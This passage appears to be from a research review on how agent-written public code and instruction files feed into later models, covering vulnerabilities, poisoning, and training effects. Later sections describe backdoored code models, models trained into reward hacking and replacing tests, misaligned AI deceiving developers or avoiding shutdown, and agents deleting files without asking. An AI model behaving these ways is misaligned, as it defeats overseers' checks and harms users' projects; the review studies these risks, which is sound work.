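Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, test whether a suspect model was distilled from a teacher model. They train some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measure how well the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter suspects, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. But a model trained on public agent-written code might fall between the two groups, so the test would need a third set of comparison models to distinguish that training from distillation.

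### Tests for training-set membership

If a model writes `handle_` functions like filedrop's, a researcher may want to know whether filedrop was in its training corpus. If the corpus is closed, the researcher can use a membership test to try to infer this from the model's behaviour.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, evaluated nine such tests on eight code models with 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. The simplest test checks how probable the model finds a piece of code, since models tend to predict text from their training data better. But they also predict short, conventional code well when they have never seen it. Another test therefore subtracts the score of a smaller reference model R from that of the model M under investigation:

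s(x) = (1/N) Σ [log p_M(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log p_R(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where N is the number of tokens in the code x. A high value means that M predicts the code unusually well compared with R, which suggests that M trained on it. The researcher needs the probability of every token to calculate this, and providers of closed models may not supply it.

These tests usually check whether the exact text was in the corpus. Li and colleagues argue that this definition is too narrow for code, because a function stays essentially the same when someone reformats it, renames its variables or adds a line. Such changes made the existing tests less accurate, and the team proposes a method that reduces this loss of accuracy.

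Near-identical copies in agent-written code also make the test harder to interpret. If ten thousand projects contain nearly the same file server, a model may predict filedrop's version very well even if filedrop was never in its corpus. Even if the test correctly finds that filedrop was absent, the model could have learned the unsafe check from the other copies. And finding that filedrop was present doesn't show that such a small project influenced the model.

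A membership test is more useful for a group of files than for a single file. Researchers could test thousands of files that contain `tmp_basket` and compare their scores with those of similar files published after the model's release. A clear difference would suggest that the company had trained on code from that agent, but only the experiment with two corpora could show that the code changed the model's habits.

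### Benefits and costs of uniform code

Tamura and Tsugawa note that consistent names can help developers find their way around unfamiliar projects. The loss of variety has been only partial, since in five of the six languages, repositories whose owners had worked together, directly or through a few others, still had more similar names than those whose owners were less closely connected.

Agents may also preserve local conventions when they work from existing code. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, when models rewrote human code, the result stayed much closer to the original than code the models wrote from scratch. New projects are therefore more likely than old ones to take on a model's default style.

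Uniformity does more harm when the shared convention is poor. A mock makes a test faster and more predictable, but the test is only reliable if the mock behaves like the part it replaces. Filedrop's tests could all pass with a mock file system and still miss a fault that real files would reveal. Hora and Robbes recommend adding guidance on mocks to instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which could correct the habit in one project without retraining the model.

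Outdated interfaces could persist in a similar way. Suppose a library replaces the function `open_share()` with a safer one but keeps the old function working for three years. Most public code still uses the old function, so an agent may choose it for new projects. The programs run and pass their tests, and the next crawl collects more examples of the old function. When the library's maintainers remove it, these projects break as soon as they update the library.

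Automatic updates only partly solve this problem. According to @IT, developers merged more than 30 million pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating libraries, in the year to September 2026. But updating a library doesn't rewrite a program's calls to an old function that still works. The library's maintainers could publish a tool that rewrites those calls, which would fix existing projects and put more examples of the new function into the next training corpus.

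## Vulnerabilities passed through public code

A vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can exploit, can stay in working code for years, whereas an outdated function call eventually breaks the program and has to be replaced. Such a flaw will spread through public code to later models if agents write it more often than people do, or if training amplifies it.

### How often published AI code is vulnerable

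*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) searched GitHub for source files with comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". It checked 7,703 files with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, which looks for weaknesses without running the code. CodeQL reported no weaknesses in 87.9% of the files and 4,241 in the other 12.1%, about 930 files.

These files mostly predate coding agents. The searches took place in February 2024, and 91.5% of the files mentioned ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything from the comment onwards as AI-generated, which may include code that people wrote. CodeQL flagged 16% to 19% of the Python files but only 2.5% to 7% of the TypeScript files. Since agents favour TypeScript, the overall rate could fall even if the code they write in each language is no more secure.

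*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones. All were from December 2024 to July 2025 and from repositories with more than 100 stars. The study searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text patterns that suggest eight types of weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

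Passwords and other credentials account for most of this gap. They appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones, perhaps because developers are more likely to have a real password at hand. The comparison is also uneven, because the human pull requests came only from projects that agents also worked on, while the width of the confidence interval implies that the agents' figure includes other projects. When Kraishan compared pull requests of similar size, agents did better only among the largest.

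Claude Code had the highest rate, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its 241 pull requests. But its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, and the difference per line was negligible.

A text search can't confirm that a flaw is exploitable, and it misses many that are. Kraishan's pattern for path traversal matches a path built inside the call that opens a file. If filedrop's agent built the path one line earlier, the search would miss the flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) lists path traversal, injection flaws and inefficient text-matching rules among the weaknesses that agents repeatedly introduced in 675 security-related pull requests.

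*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, those without any discussion, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. Agents introduced 48 types of weakness in these pull requests and fixed 49.

The comparison with human code matters more for later models than the rate itself. If agents and people write a flaw equally often, a larger share of agent-written code doesn't make that flaw more common in the corpus. Kraishan found no type of weakness that was significantly more common in the agents' pull requests overall. This is reassuring, but it covers only eight patterns in agents from early 2025 and excludes flaws that a text search can't detect.

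### Mistakes that different models share

Laboratory studies report much higher rates, partly because researchers choose tasks where mistakes are likely. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports detected vulnerabilities in 37% to 41% of the Python samples generated by three open models, but in only about 1% of the C samples.

The low figure for C may reflect what the scanner could detect. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models 500 security-critical tasks, and their own tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. In C, all seven models tended to leave out the same check. To store n whole numbers of four bytes each, they requested memory with

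`malloc(n * sizeof(int))`

without checking that n was small enough. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 4,294,967,296. If n is 1,073,741,825, the product should be 4,294,967,300, but it wraps round to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes, writes far more than that and overwrites other data.

The tool expresses the condition for such an error as a formula and uses Z3, a mathematical solver, to search for a value that satisfies it. The solver confirmed 1,055 flaws this way. In a smaller test, six widely used scanners together missed 88 of 90 flaws that the solver confirmed.

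The proof covers the arithmetic but not the conditions the program runs in. The multiplication above gives the correct result on a 64-bit computer, and other code in a real project may limit n. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the tool. They demonstrated six of seven selected flaws in test programs, but 55.8% is best read as the rate for one tool on difficult tasks.

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write the same three office scripts. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 kinds of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three chatbots. Path traversal appeared in scripts for all three tasks. The chatbots had similar numbers of vulnerabilities, but this means little because Claude Code could list at most five per script and did so every time.

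*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that each model has its own distribution of weaknesses, which recurs even across unrelated kinds of application. Two models can therefore both write path traversal flaws, but in different situations or at different rates.

Shared mistakes matter more than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose agents from four companies wrote 70% of a corpus's examples of some task, in equal parts, and people wrote the rest without mistakes. If each company's agents make a different mistake 80% of the time, each mistake appears in 14% of the examples. If they all make the same mistake, it appears in 56%. Either way, 44% of the examples are correct, so a model that always produced the most common version would write correct code in the first case and repeat the shared mistake in the second.

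A shared flaw is also easier to exploit because an attacker can search public code for one pattern, as Akhoundali and colleagues did. And if agents from two companies miss the same flaws, having one review the other's code adds less protection.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes the errors that models share to vulnerable patterns in their similar training data. Blain and Noiseux likewise suspect that models learned to omit the memory check from C code online. But omitting a check is also simpler than writing one, so models could make the same mistake without learning it from the same code.

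### Known vulnerabilities in a training corpus

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for known vulnerabilities in the most heavily deduplicated training set of The Stack v2. They calculated a fingerprint of each file's contents and looked it up in World of Code, a database of file histories from nearly all public repositories. If the file had a later version anywhere, they checked whether the message of the commit that changed it contained a CVE number, the public identifier of a known vulnerability.

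According to these messages, 19,944 of about 87 million files, or about one in 4,400, had a later version that fixed a known vulnerability. The messages mentioned 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

Many of these fixes could have reached the corpus. The median date of all the updates the team found, not just security fixes, was June 2020, more than three years before the corpus's snapshot. The corpus holds the latest version of each repository, so many of the outdated files are probably copies in other projects, which a library's maintainers don't update when they fix the original.

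The count leaves out every flaw without a CVE number in a commit message. If filedrop's owner corrected the path check with the commit message "fix download bug", the count would miss the old version. The count can also include files that weren't vulnerable, because a security commit may change those too.

Scanning the code itself gives a much higher figure. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit, a Python security scanner, on 113,811 functions from CodeSearchNet, an older dataset of GitHub code. It flagged 6,965 of them (about 6%). The flagged results included false positives and relatively minor problems, such as web requests without a time limit. The CVE search, by contrast, covered only vulnerabilities that someone had publicly identified. Neither figure measures how many of the flaws a later model learns to write.

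### Does vulnerable training code cause vulnerable output?

Finding the same flaw in a corpus and in a model's output doesn't prove that one caused the other. Ten papers found by He and colleagues link vulnerable training code to insecure output, but some examined only a corpus or only a model's answers. Jahanshahi and Mockus say the effect of their 19,944 files on model output still needs direct testing.

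*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) found that Copilot often reproduced code from real projects exactly. Sometimes it reproduced the vulnerable version and sometimes the corrected one, with neither clearly more common. Both versions may have been in its training data, but the researchers could not check because they had no access to that data.

To test the effect directly, Xia and Alalfi trained one copy of CodeT5, a small code model, on all 113,811 functions and another on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged. They gave both models five tasks with well-known security risks. In one, each model had to write a function that looks up a username in a database. The model trained on all the functions inserted the username directly into the database command, a flaw known as SQL injection that could let an attacker add their own commands. The other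 model passed the username separately, which is the safe method.

This is the predicted result, but it provides very little evidence. Both database functions needed corrections before they would run, and the output for at least three of the other tasks was too poor to assess. Each model also gave the same answer every time, so repeating the tasks added no evidence. CodeT5 had already been trained on public code before the experiment, so removing flagged functions could not remove everything it had learned about unsafe code. Xia and Alalfi call the result "weak but supporting evidence".

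*Poison with Style* (2026) fine-tuned code models on vulnerable code from The Stack and reported no significant increase in some serious vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which runs an attacker's script in another visitor's browser) and command injection. The claim about command injection cannot be right, because the paper also says there was too little vulnerable code to fine-tune a model for that flaw. The other two results suggest that training on real vulnerable code does not automatically make a model write more of it.

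Removing defective examples may also have little effect on other kinds of error. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing training code with syntax errors reduced invalid output from 7.13% to 6.68%. Most of the invalid output must have come from other causes or from errors the model learned elsewhere.

The evidence is clearer for deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in training data. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), vulnerable code rose from 0% to as much as 41% of the output when 20 vulnerable samples made up 2.9% of the training set. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a model that learned to insert exploitable bugs under a particular condition and kept doing so after safety training.

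These experiments show that vulnerable examples can cause vulnerable output, but they can't be used to estimate how much models amplify vulnerabilities in ordinary public code. Dividing 41% by 2.9% gives about 14, but this overstates the amplification because the planted samples applied to the test tasks and must have made up more than 2.9% of the training examples for such tasks. The training set also had only about 700 examples, whereas in a real corpus a flaw like filedrop's appears alongside many safe programs for the same task.

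The experiment proposed for `tmp_basket` would give a better estimate if researchers varied the share of file-sharing programs with the unsafe check instead.

### Training, scanners and automatic fixes

Training on secure examples can greatly reduce vulnerabilities. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of reducing them on five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Fine-tuning on secure code worked best, leaving about 80% fewer vulnerabilities than the next-best method. All four methods could eliminate SQL injection, but some other flaws, such as missing limits on how often a user can send requests, were harder to correct.

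Some corrections created new weaknesses, often through faulty checks on user input. Filedrop's path check is a mistake of this kind. Training that rewards visible precautions could produce more faulty checks unless the tests include attacks.

The quality of secure examples seems to matter more than their number. A set of manually selected security fixes, cited by He and colleagues, improved security more than an unselected set about 19 times as large.

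Scanners can also help before anyone publishes the code. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, gave models CodeQL's findings and asked them to repair their programs. All the models improved. GPT-4o improved the most, and its rate of the targeted vulnerabilities fell by 7.3% to 15.7%, depending on the set of tasks. When the models instead wrote their own security warnings before coding, the average improvement was only 1.9%.

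A model may miss a flaw while writing code but recognise it afterwards. Blain and Noiseux gave models 89 of their own programs with confirmed flaws, and the models identified 70 of them as vulnerable. An agent that reviewed its work before each commit could therefore keep many flaws out of public code, if it also repaired them correctly.

Later review can catch others that existing review missed. The automated reviewer in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) examined past pull requests from real projects and found twelve vulnerabilities that nobody had publicly reported. The researchers confirmed each one with a working demonstration of the attack.

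Instructions to write secure code have had mixed results. In *Broken by Default*, they lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8% and had almost no effect on memory allocation. But Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found that a general security instruction substantially improved the security of web applications written by agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. They used newer models and tested the applications with real attacks. Agents can also copy flaws from code they read, although *SoK* (2025) found no significant effect from a single vulnerable example in a prompt.

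Improvements in programming languages can make a flaw harmless without removing it from the corpus. Blain and Noiseux describe a path traversal attack that failed because Python 3.12 blocked it at runtime. The unsafe code remained, so a later model could learn it and reproduce it where that protection is missing.

All these measures work best on flaws that a tool or reviewer can recognise. If developers use the same scanner to correct agents' code, select training data and reward models, they will remove only the flaws it detects. Scans would then find fewer flaws in the published code, but those the scanner misses, such as the missing memory check, could remain as common as before.

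### Are newer models safer?

Newer models appear to write somewhat more secure code, but few studies compare successive models under the same conditions. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which newer models wrote fewer vulnerabilities but still a considerable number. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 40% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable, and a later replication that found about 27%.

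*Broken by Default* includes an older and a newer model from both OpenAI and Meta. The tool flagged 62.4% of programs by GPT-4o and 54.0% by the newer GPT-4.1. It flagged 58.4% by Llama 3.3 70B and 60.6% by the newer Llama 4 Scout. With 500 programs per model, chance could easily explain the difference of about two percentage points between the Llama models, but is less likely to explain the difference of about eight points between the OpenAI models. All four models are now old, and Llama 4 Scout also differs from Llama 3.3 in design.

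A fair test of the question would give successive models from one company the same tasks and agent software, then attack the finished programs. It would also need to record how many programs worked, since a program that never opens a file can't have a path traversal flaw. Comparing many models from different companies would not settle the question, because they differ in size, training and price as well as release date. Newer models may also write longer programs with more features, which gives them more opportunities for mistakes, as with Claude Code's large pull requests.

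Newer models may also become safer while public code does not, because years of earlier agent-written code stay in the corpus. A company that trained on that code and did less security work would end up with a model that writes less secure code.

### Invented package names

Models sometimes write code that depends on packages that don't exist. A package is a reusable piece of software that developers download by name from a public registry. Suppose filedrop's agent adds `filedrop-safepath` to the list of required packages, but no package has that name. The installation fails, and the owner will probably notice and remove the name from the list.

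If the owner publishes the project without testing the installation, the name can enter a training corpus. Anyone can then register a package under that name, including an attacker who has seen it in public code. If an attacker does, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's software. Developers no longer see an error message that would warn them, so more projects with the name may survive long enough for a crawler to collect them.

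Like any habit without a human source, an invented package name dies out unless κα is at least 1, and for most tasks the agents' share is probably too low for that. The name is more likely to persist in code for a new framework, where there is less human code to counteract it. He and colleagues cite a study in which models invented package names about 10% more often for recent topics, so the problem may be greatest there.

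Once someone registers the package, people may install it and mention it in their own projects, which raises b, the human rate, above zero. The name can then persist even if κα is below 1. A tool that only checks whether a package exists would also no longer flag the name as invented. A more useful check would compare dates, because if a package was registered after its name first appeared in public code, the name may have started as a model's mistake.

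## Instruction files as training text

Public repositories also contain text written for coding agents, such as the two lines in filedrop's AGENTS.md, "run the tests before every commit" and "do not stop to ask for confirmation". Later models train on lines like these along with the code, and could learn several things from them.

### Rules, commands and prohibitions

Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars for *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of instruction files. The census treats the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md in a project's top folder as one set of instructions. The median set has 818 words. On average, 53% of the statements in a set are rules, 30% describe the project and 18% are references, such as commands and links.

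| Subject | Sets with at least one such rule | Invented example for filedrop |
|---|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% | "Start request functions with `handle_`" |
| Building, environment and delivery | 72.6% | "Use Python 3.12" |
| The agent's workflow and conduct | 67.3% | "Do not stop to ask for confirmation" |
| Checks before calling work finished | 49.7% | "Run the tests before every commit" |
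| Writing tests | 48.2% | "Add a test for every new function" |
| The instruction files themselves | 44.3% | "Update this file when folders move" |

The last three subjects are narrower than the first three, so the rows overlap. The percentages are approximate because language models sorted the statements. In a check of 60 statements, Zarzycki agreed with the best model on the broad subject area half the time, and with the other models less often.

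About 78% of the sets of instructions prohibit something, though prohibitions make up 16% of the average set. Among files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% forbid agents to weaken a test to make it pass. Most instructions (74%) come without a reason. Projects differ on whether agents should identify themselves. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit naming the AI and 3.5% require it, whereas rules on pull requests more often require disclosure.

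Security is a less common topic. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. It found instructions about testing in 75.9% of the sample but about security in only 14.8%. Filedrop's file is typical, since it mentions tests but not unsafe paths. An earlier study of CLAUDE.md files, *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), found that commands for building and running the software were the most common content.

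Projects can also set permissions in separate settings files. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues describe files that list which actions an agent may take alone, which need a developer's approval and which are forbidden. They don't count how many projects give their agents broad permissions.

### How common the files are and who writes them

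Of the newer projects that Robbes and colleagues examined in April 2026, 48.2% had committed at least one agent file, compared with 12.3% of the older projects. Of the newer projects whose agent files they measured, 21.2% had more than 1,000 lines in those files combined. That is far longer than Zarzycki's median of 818 words, but it counts every agent file in a project, and a tenth of the measured projects had more than 20 agent files.

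Zarzycki found instruction files in 26.3% of repositories in October 2026. That share is lower partly because the census includes projects of any age and counts only two file names in one folder. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, the share was 59.6%.

Agents write some of these files. In Zarzycki's census, 17.7% of the instruction sets first appeared in a commit that carried an agent's mark, and 24.5% of all 106,279 commits that touched the files carried one. As with other commits, some agents' work has no mark, and a developer may have dictated some of the marked text.

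Claude Code and Codex both have an `/init` command that drafts an instruction file, and 15.8% of the sets still contain an opening line or headings typical of these drafts. The share is 17.1% in the census's least popular group and 9.4% in its most popular, so it may be even higher for obscure projects like filedrop.

Most files keep growing after the first draft. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the median edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every type of file. One of their examples tells agents to update the file whenever they learn something that could matter for future tasks. An agent that follows this instruction writes rules that later agents can use without being trained on them. If the project is in a full-history corpus, a later model also trains on every version of those rules.

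### Plans and notes

Some repositories also contain plans that an agent wrote before it started work. Robbes and colleagues describe detailed implementation plans and "memory banks", a system of guidance files that the agent Cline encourages its users to keep. On 20 October 2025, a GitHub search returned about 23,000 matches for folders named `memory-bank`, compared with 110,000 for CLAUDE.md and 37,500 for AGENTS.md. One project can account for several matches, and some matches may be false positives.

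Plans show more about an agent's conduct than rules do. Suppose filedrop's agent commits a plan to delete the old upload folder, rewrite the download function and run the tests, with no step for asking the owner. A model trained on thousands of such plans could learn from the omission that agents delete folders without asking. That lesson might be wrong, because the plan records only what the agent intended, and the owner may have approved the deletion during the session.

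### Three things a model could learn

| What the model learns | How to test it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| How to write an instruction file | Ask for an AGENTS.md for a new project | The file contains "do not stop to ask for confirmation" |
| What people usually tell agents | Ask what such files say about confirmation | The model answers that many tell agents not to ask |
| How agents usually behave | Give the model a task in a folder with no instruction file | The model deletes a file without asking |

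The most likely result of pretraining a model on instruction files is that it learns to write them, because pretraining directly trains it to do this. The opening line from Claude Code's `/init` appears in 692 of the 5,998 instruction sets, so a model has many chances to learn it. Deduplication would remove few copies of the line, since only 1.0% of the sets are near-duplicates of another owner's file.

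A model can learn what people tell agents as a fact, just as it can learn that many projects use TypeScript, without changing its own behaviour.

It is harder to predict what a model would learn about how agents behave, because a rule can be evidence that agents do the opposite. People have little reason to write "do not stop to ask for confirmation" unless agents do stop to ask, and a rule against weakening tests suggests that some agents weaken them. A model might therefore learn that agents often do what the rules forbid. This is plausible, but the studies of instruction files above did not test it.

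### Predicting an instruction and obeying it

The difference between predicting and obeying the line about confirmation can be expressed as three probabilities:

- **Writing:** P(the line | the earlier text of the file)
- **Obeying:** P(the agent does not ask | a task and the line)
- **Default behaviour:** P(the agent does not ask | the same task without the line)

The only direct effect of pretraining on filedrop's AGENTS.md is to make a model more likely to write the line. If a model without post-training is given the file, it will probably continue with another rule, because one rule usually follows another in such files.

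To learn to obey, a model needs examples in which an instruction comes before the matching behaviour. Post-training supplies many. Finished code in a repository rarely does, because it doesn't show, for instance, whether the agent asked before writing it. A published session log could show this.

Agents seem to follow many of the rules they read while working. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied two projects that added a rule requiring four-space indentation. The share of agent-written lines that broke the rule fell from 61% to 11% in the project that used Claude Code, and from 20% to 8% in the project that used Copilot. Two projects are too few to prove that the rule caused the change, and a formatting tool introduced at the same time would have had the same effect. If the rule worked, it could also influence later models indirectly, because the next crawl would collect more code with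 four-space indentation.

Agents can skip confirmation more often without any change in their default behaviour, simply because more instruction files tell them to. Suppose an agent skips confirmation in 95% of sessions where a file tells it to and in 5% of the others. If the share of projects with such a file rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 14% to 50% with the same model. A drop in how often agents ask would therefore not by itself show that they learned this in training.

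### Training on documents about AI

Two experiments tested whether text about AI can change a model's default behaviour. They examined out-of-context reasoning, in which a model acts on information that was in its training documents but is not in the prompt.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One trained on 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text, and another trained on such text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on the first model's text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts as its developers intend in one set of documents and is misaligned in the other, meaning it acts against their intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

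The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios, but the team wrote none for the other 1,503. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
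| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even in scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that documents about misconduct cause misconduct is much weaker. Random guessing would produce the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 51% doesn't show a preference for it, and the misconduct documents made no difference in the other scenarios. Each model was also trained only once, and choosing between two written actions is much simpler than working as an agent.

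All four models then received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Under a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of the scenarios that had matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI had a lower rate than the one trained with ordinary text, so the harmful effect did not last.

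The timing of the documents also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the final rate was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% they measured when they included such documents throughout. Documents about misaligned AI could also cause a lasting increase if they came late. Instruction files might therefore have more influence if a company uses recent repositories late in training.

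*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which Anthropic published in January 2025, describes an earlier experiment on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that always reward hacks when it can and the other a Claude that never does. None of the documents demonstrated how to reward hack. The team then continued training pretrained models on one set or the other, with 92 to 150 million tokens per set.

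In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the documents about a Claude that never reward hacks lowered it to 3.5%. A Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, showed a similar pattern, but one model in the series showed no increase. The documents about a Claude that never reward hacks also made the largest model reason about reward more often (in 2.2% of answers instead of 0.5%). The researchers think this is because some of those documents discuss how to maximise reward honestly.

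A more serious behaviour, trying to replace the test, was rare. When the team gave programming problems and flawed grading code to a Haiku model trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude, it did this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without those documents. At that stage, the model's only post-training had rewarded it for using the correct answer format.

More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. Effects that post-training had suppressed could also return. In one test, models that initially showed little reasoning about reward went through reinforcement learning with a scoring rule they could exploit. Those previously trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude then reasoned about reward much more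 often than the others.

Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that placing so many documents on one subject at the end of pretraining strengthened the effect.

Neither experiment tested instruction files directly. Their documents described how an AI behaves and often why, whereas instruction files mostly give commands without reasons. The controlled studies that Zarzycki reviews found that the files had mixed effects on agents' success and costs, but didn't measure what a model learns by training on them. The two experiments make it plausible that training on instruction files could change a model's default behaviour, but they don't show that it does.

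### "Skip confirmation prompts" in thousands of files

Suppose 5,000 public projects have an instruction file that says "skip confirmation prompts", and a company trains a new model on all of them. For the model to skip confirmation when no file tells it to, four things would have to hold:

1. The model would have to learn that agents skip confirmation, rather than only that people tell them to. Plans, session logs or articles about agents could help it make this connection.
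2. It would have to apply this to itself when it works as an agent.
3. The tendency would have to survive post-training, in which the company may reward the model for asking before risky actions.
4. The agent's software would have to allow it. If the software itself asks the developer before every deletion, the model can't skip that step.

A strong effect is also unlikely because the files would contain so little text. At 1,100 tokens each, the 5,000 files would total 5.5 million tokens, or about one in 900,000 in a corpus the size of The Stack v3. The synthetic documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues made up a share roughly 9,000 times as large. The instruction to skip confirmation would account for perhaps 40,000 of the 5.5 million tokens.

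A simpler mechanism does not require any change in default behaviour. If the new model learns to write instruction files from these examples, it may put "skip confirmation prompts" into the files it drafts for new projects. Agents working on those projects then read the line and obey it. The next crawl collects the new files, so the line can spread in the same way as an unsafe path check.

Researchers could distinguish the two paths by repeating the experiment proposed for `tmp_basket` with this line instead of the folder name. After identical post-training, they would ask both groups of models to write an AGENTS.md and, separately, to complete tasks that involve deleting files in a folder with no instructions. If the groups differed only in the AGENTS.md files they wrote, the line would have spread as text without changing the models' default behaviour. A third corpus could replace the command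 with a statement that agents skip confirmation, to test whether commands and descriptions affect models in the same way.

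## Whether code can pass on general dispositions

The habits and instructions that a later model could learn from filedrop are all visible in its files. A disposition is a broader tendency, such as carelessness, cheating on tests or disregard for instructions, that affects many kinds of task. A model that trains on filedrop and then writes the same unsafe path check has learned a pattern. If it also became careless about deleting files or giving medical advice, it would have acquired a disposition that isn't written anywhere in filedrop.

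Laboratory experiments have produced two effects of this kind. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output acquires a trait of that model, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant, without warning, supplies code with vulnerabilities the user did not ask for. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

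The team also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had users explain that they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code could not alone have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational requests gave the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, whereas the original examples implied malicious intent.

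Later experiments make this contrast less clear. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o reached 0.3% in that test, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 1.75% to 5.25% after training on insecure code, and 6.25% in one run with the educational version. The uncertainty ranges are too wide to say which dataset led to more misalignment.

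In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to investigate what changes inside the model. This tool separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

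The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning then strengthens one that makes the insecure answers more probable. If so, the code would bring out a disposition the model already had, so the code would not need to contain much information about it.

### Flaws that nobody intended

The assistant in the original experiment supplied insecure code as if on purpose, whereas filedrop's path check is a mistake. Wang and colleagues also tested real mistakes by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for public projects. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but those models were often incoherent. Among models that stayed mostly coherent, misalignment was below 1%. The toxic persona feature was not very active, and training on secure human code had broadly similar effects. Ordinary human mistakes therefore don't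 seem to cause emergent misalignment, at least in this setting.

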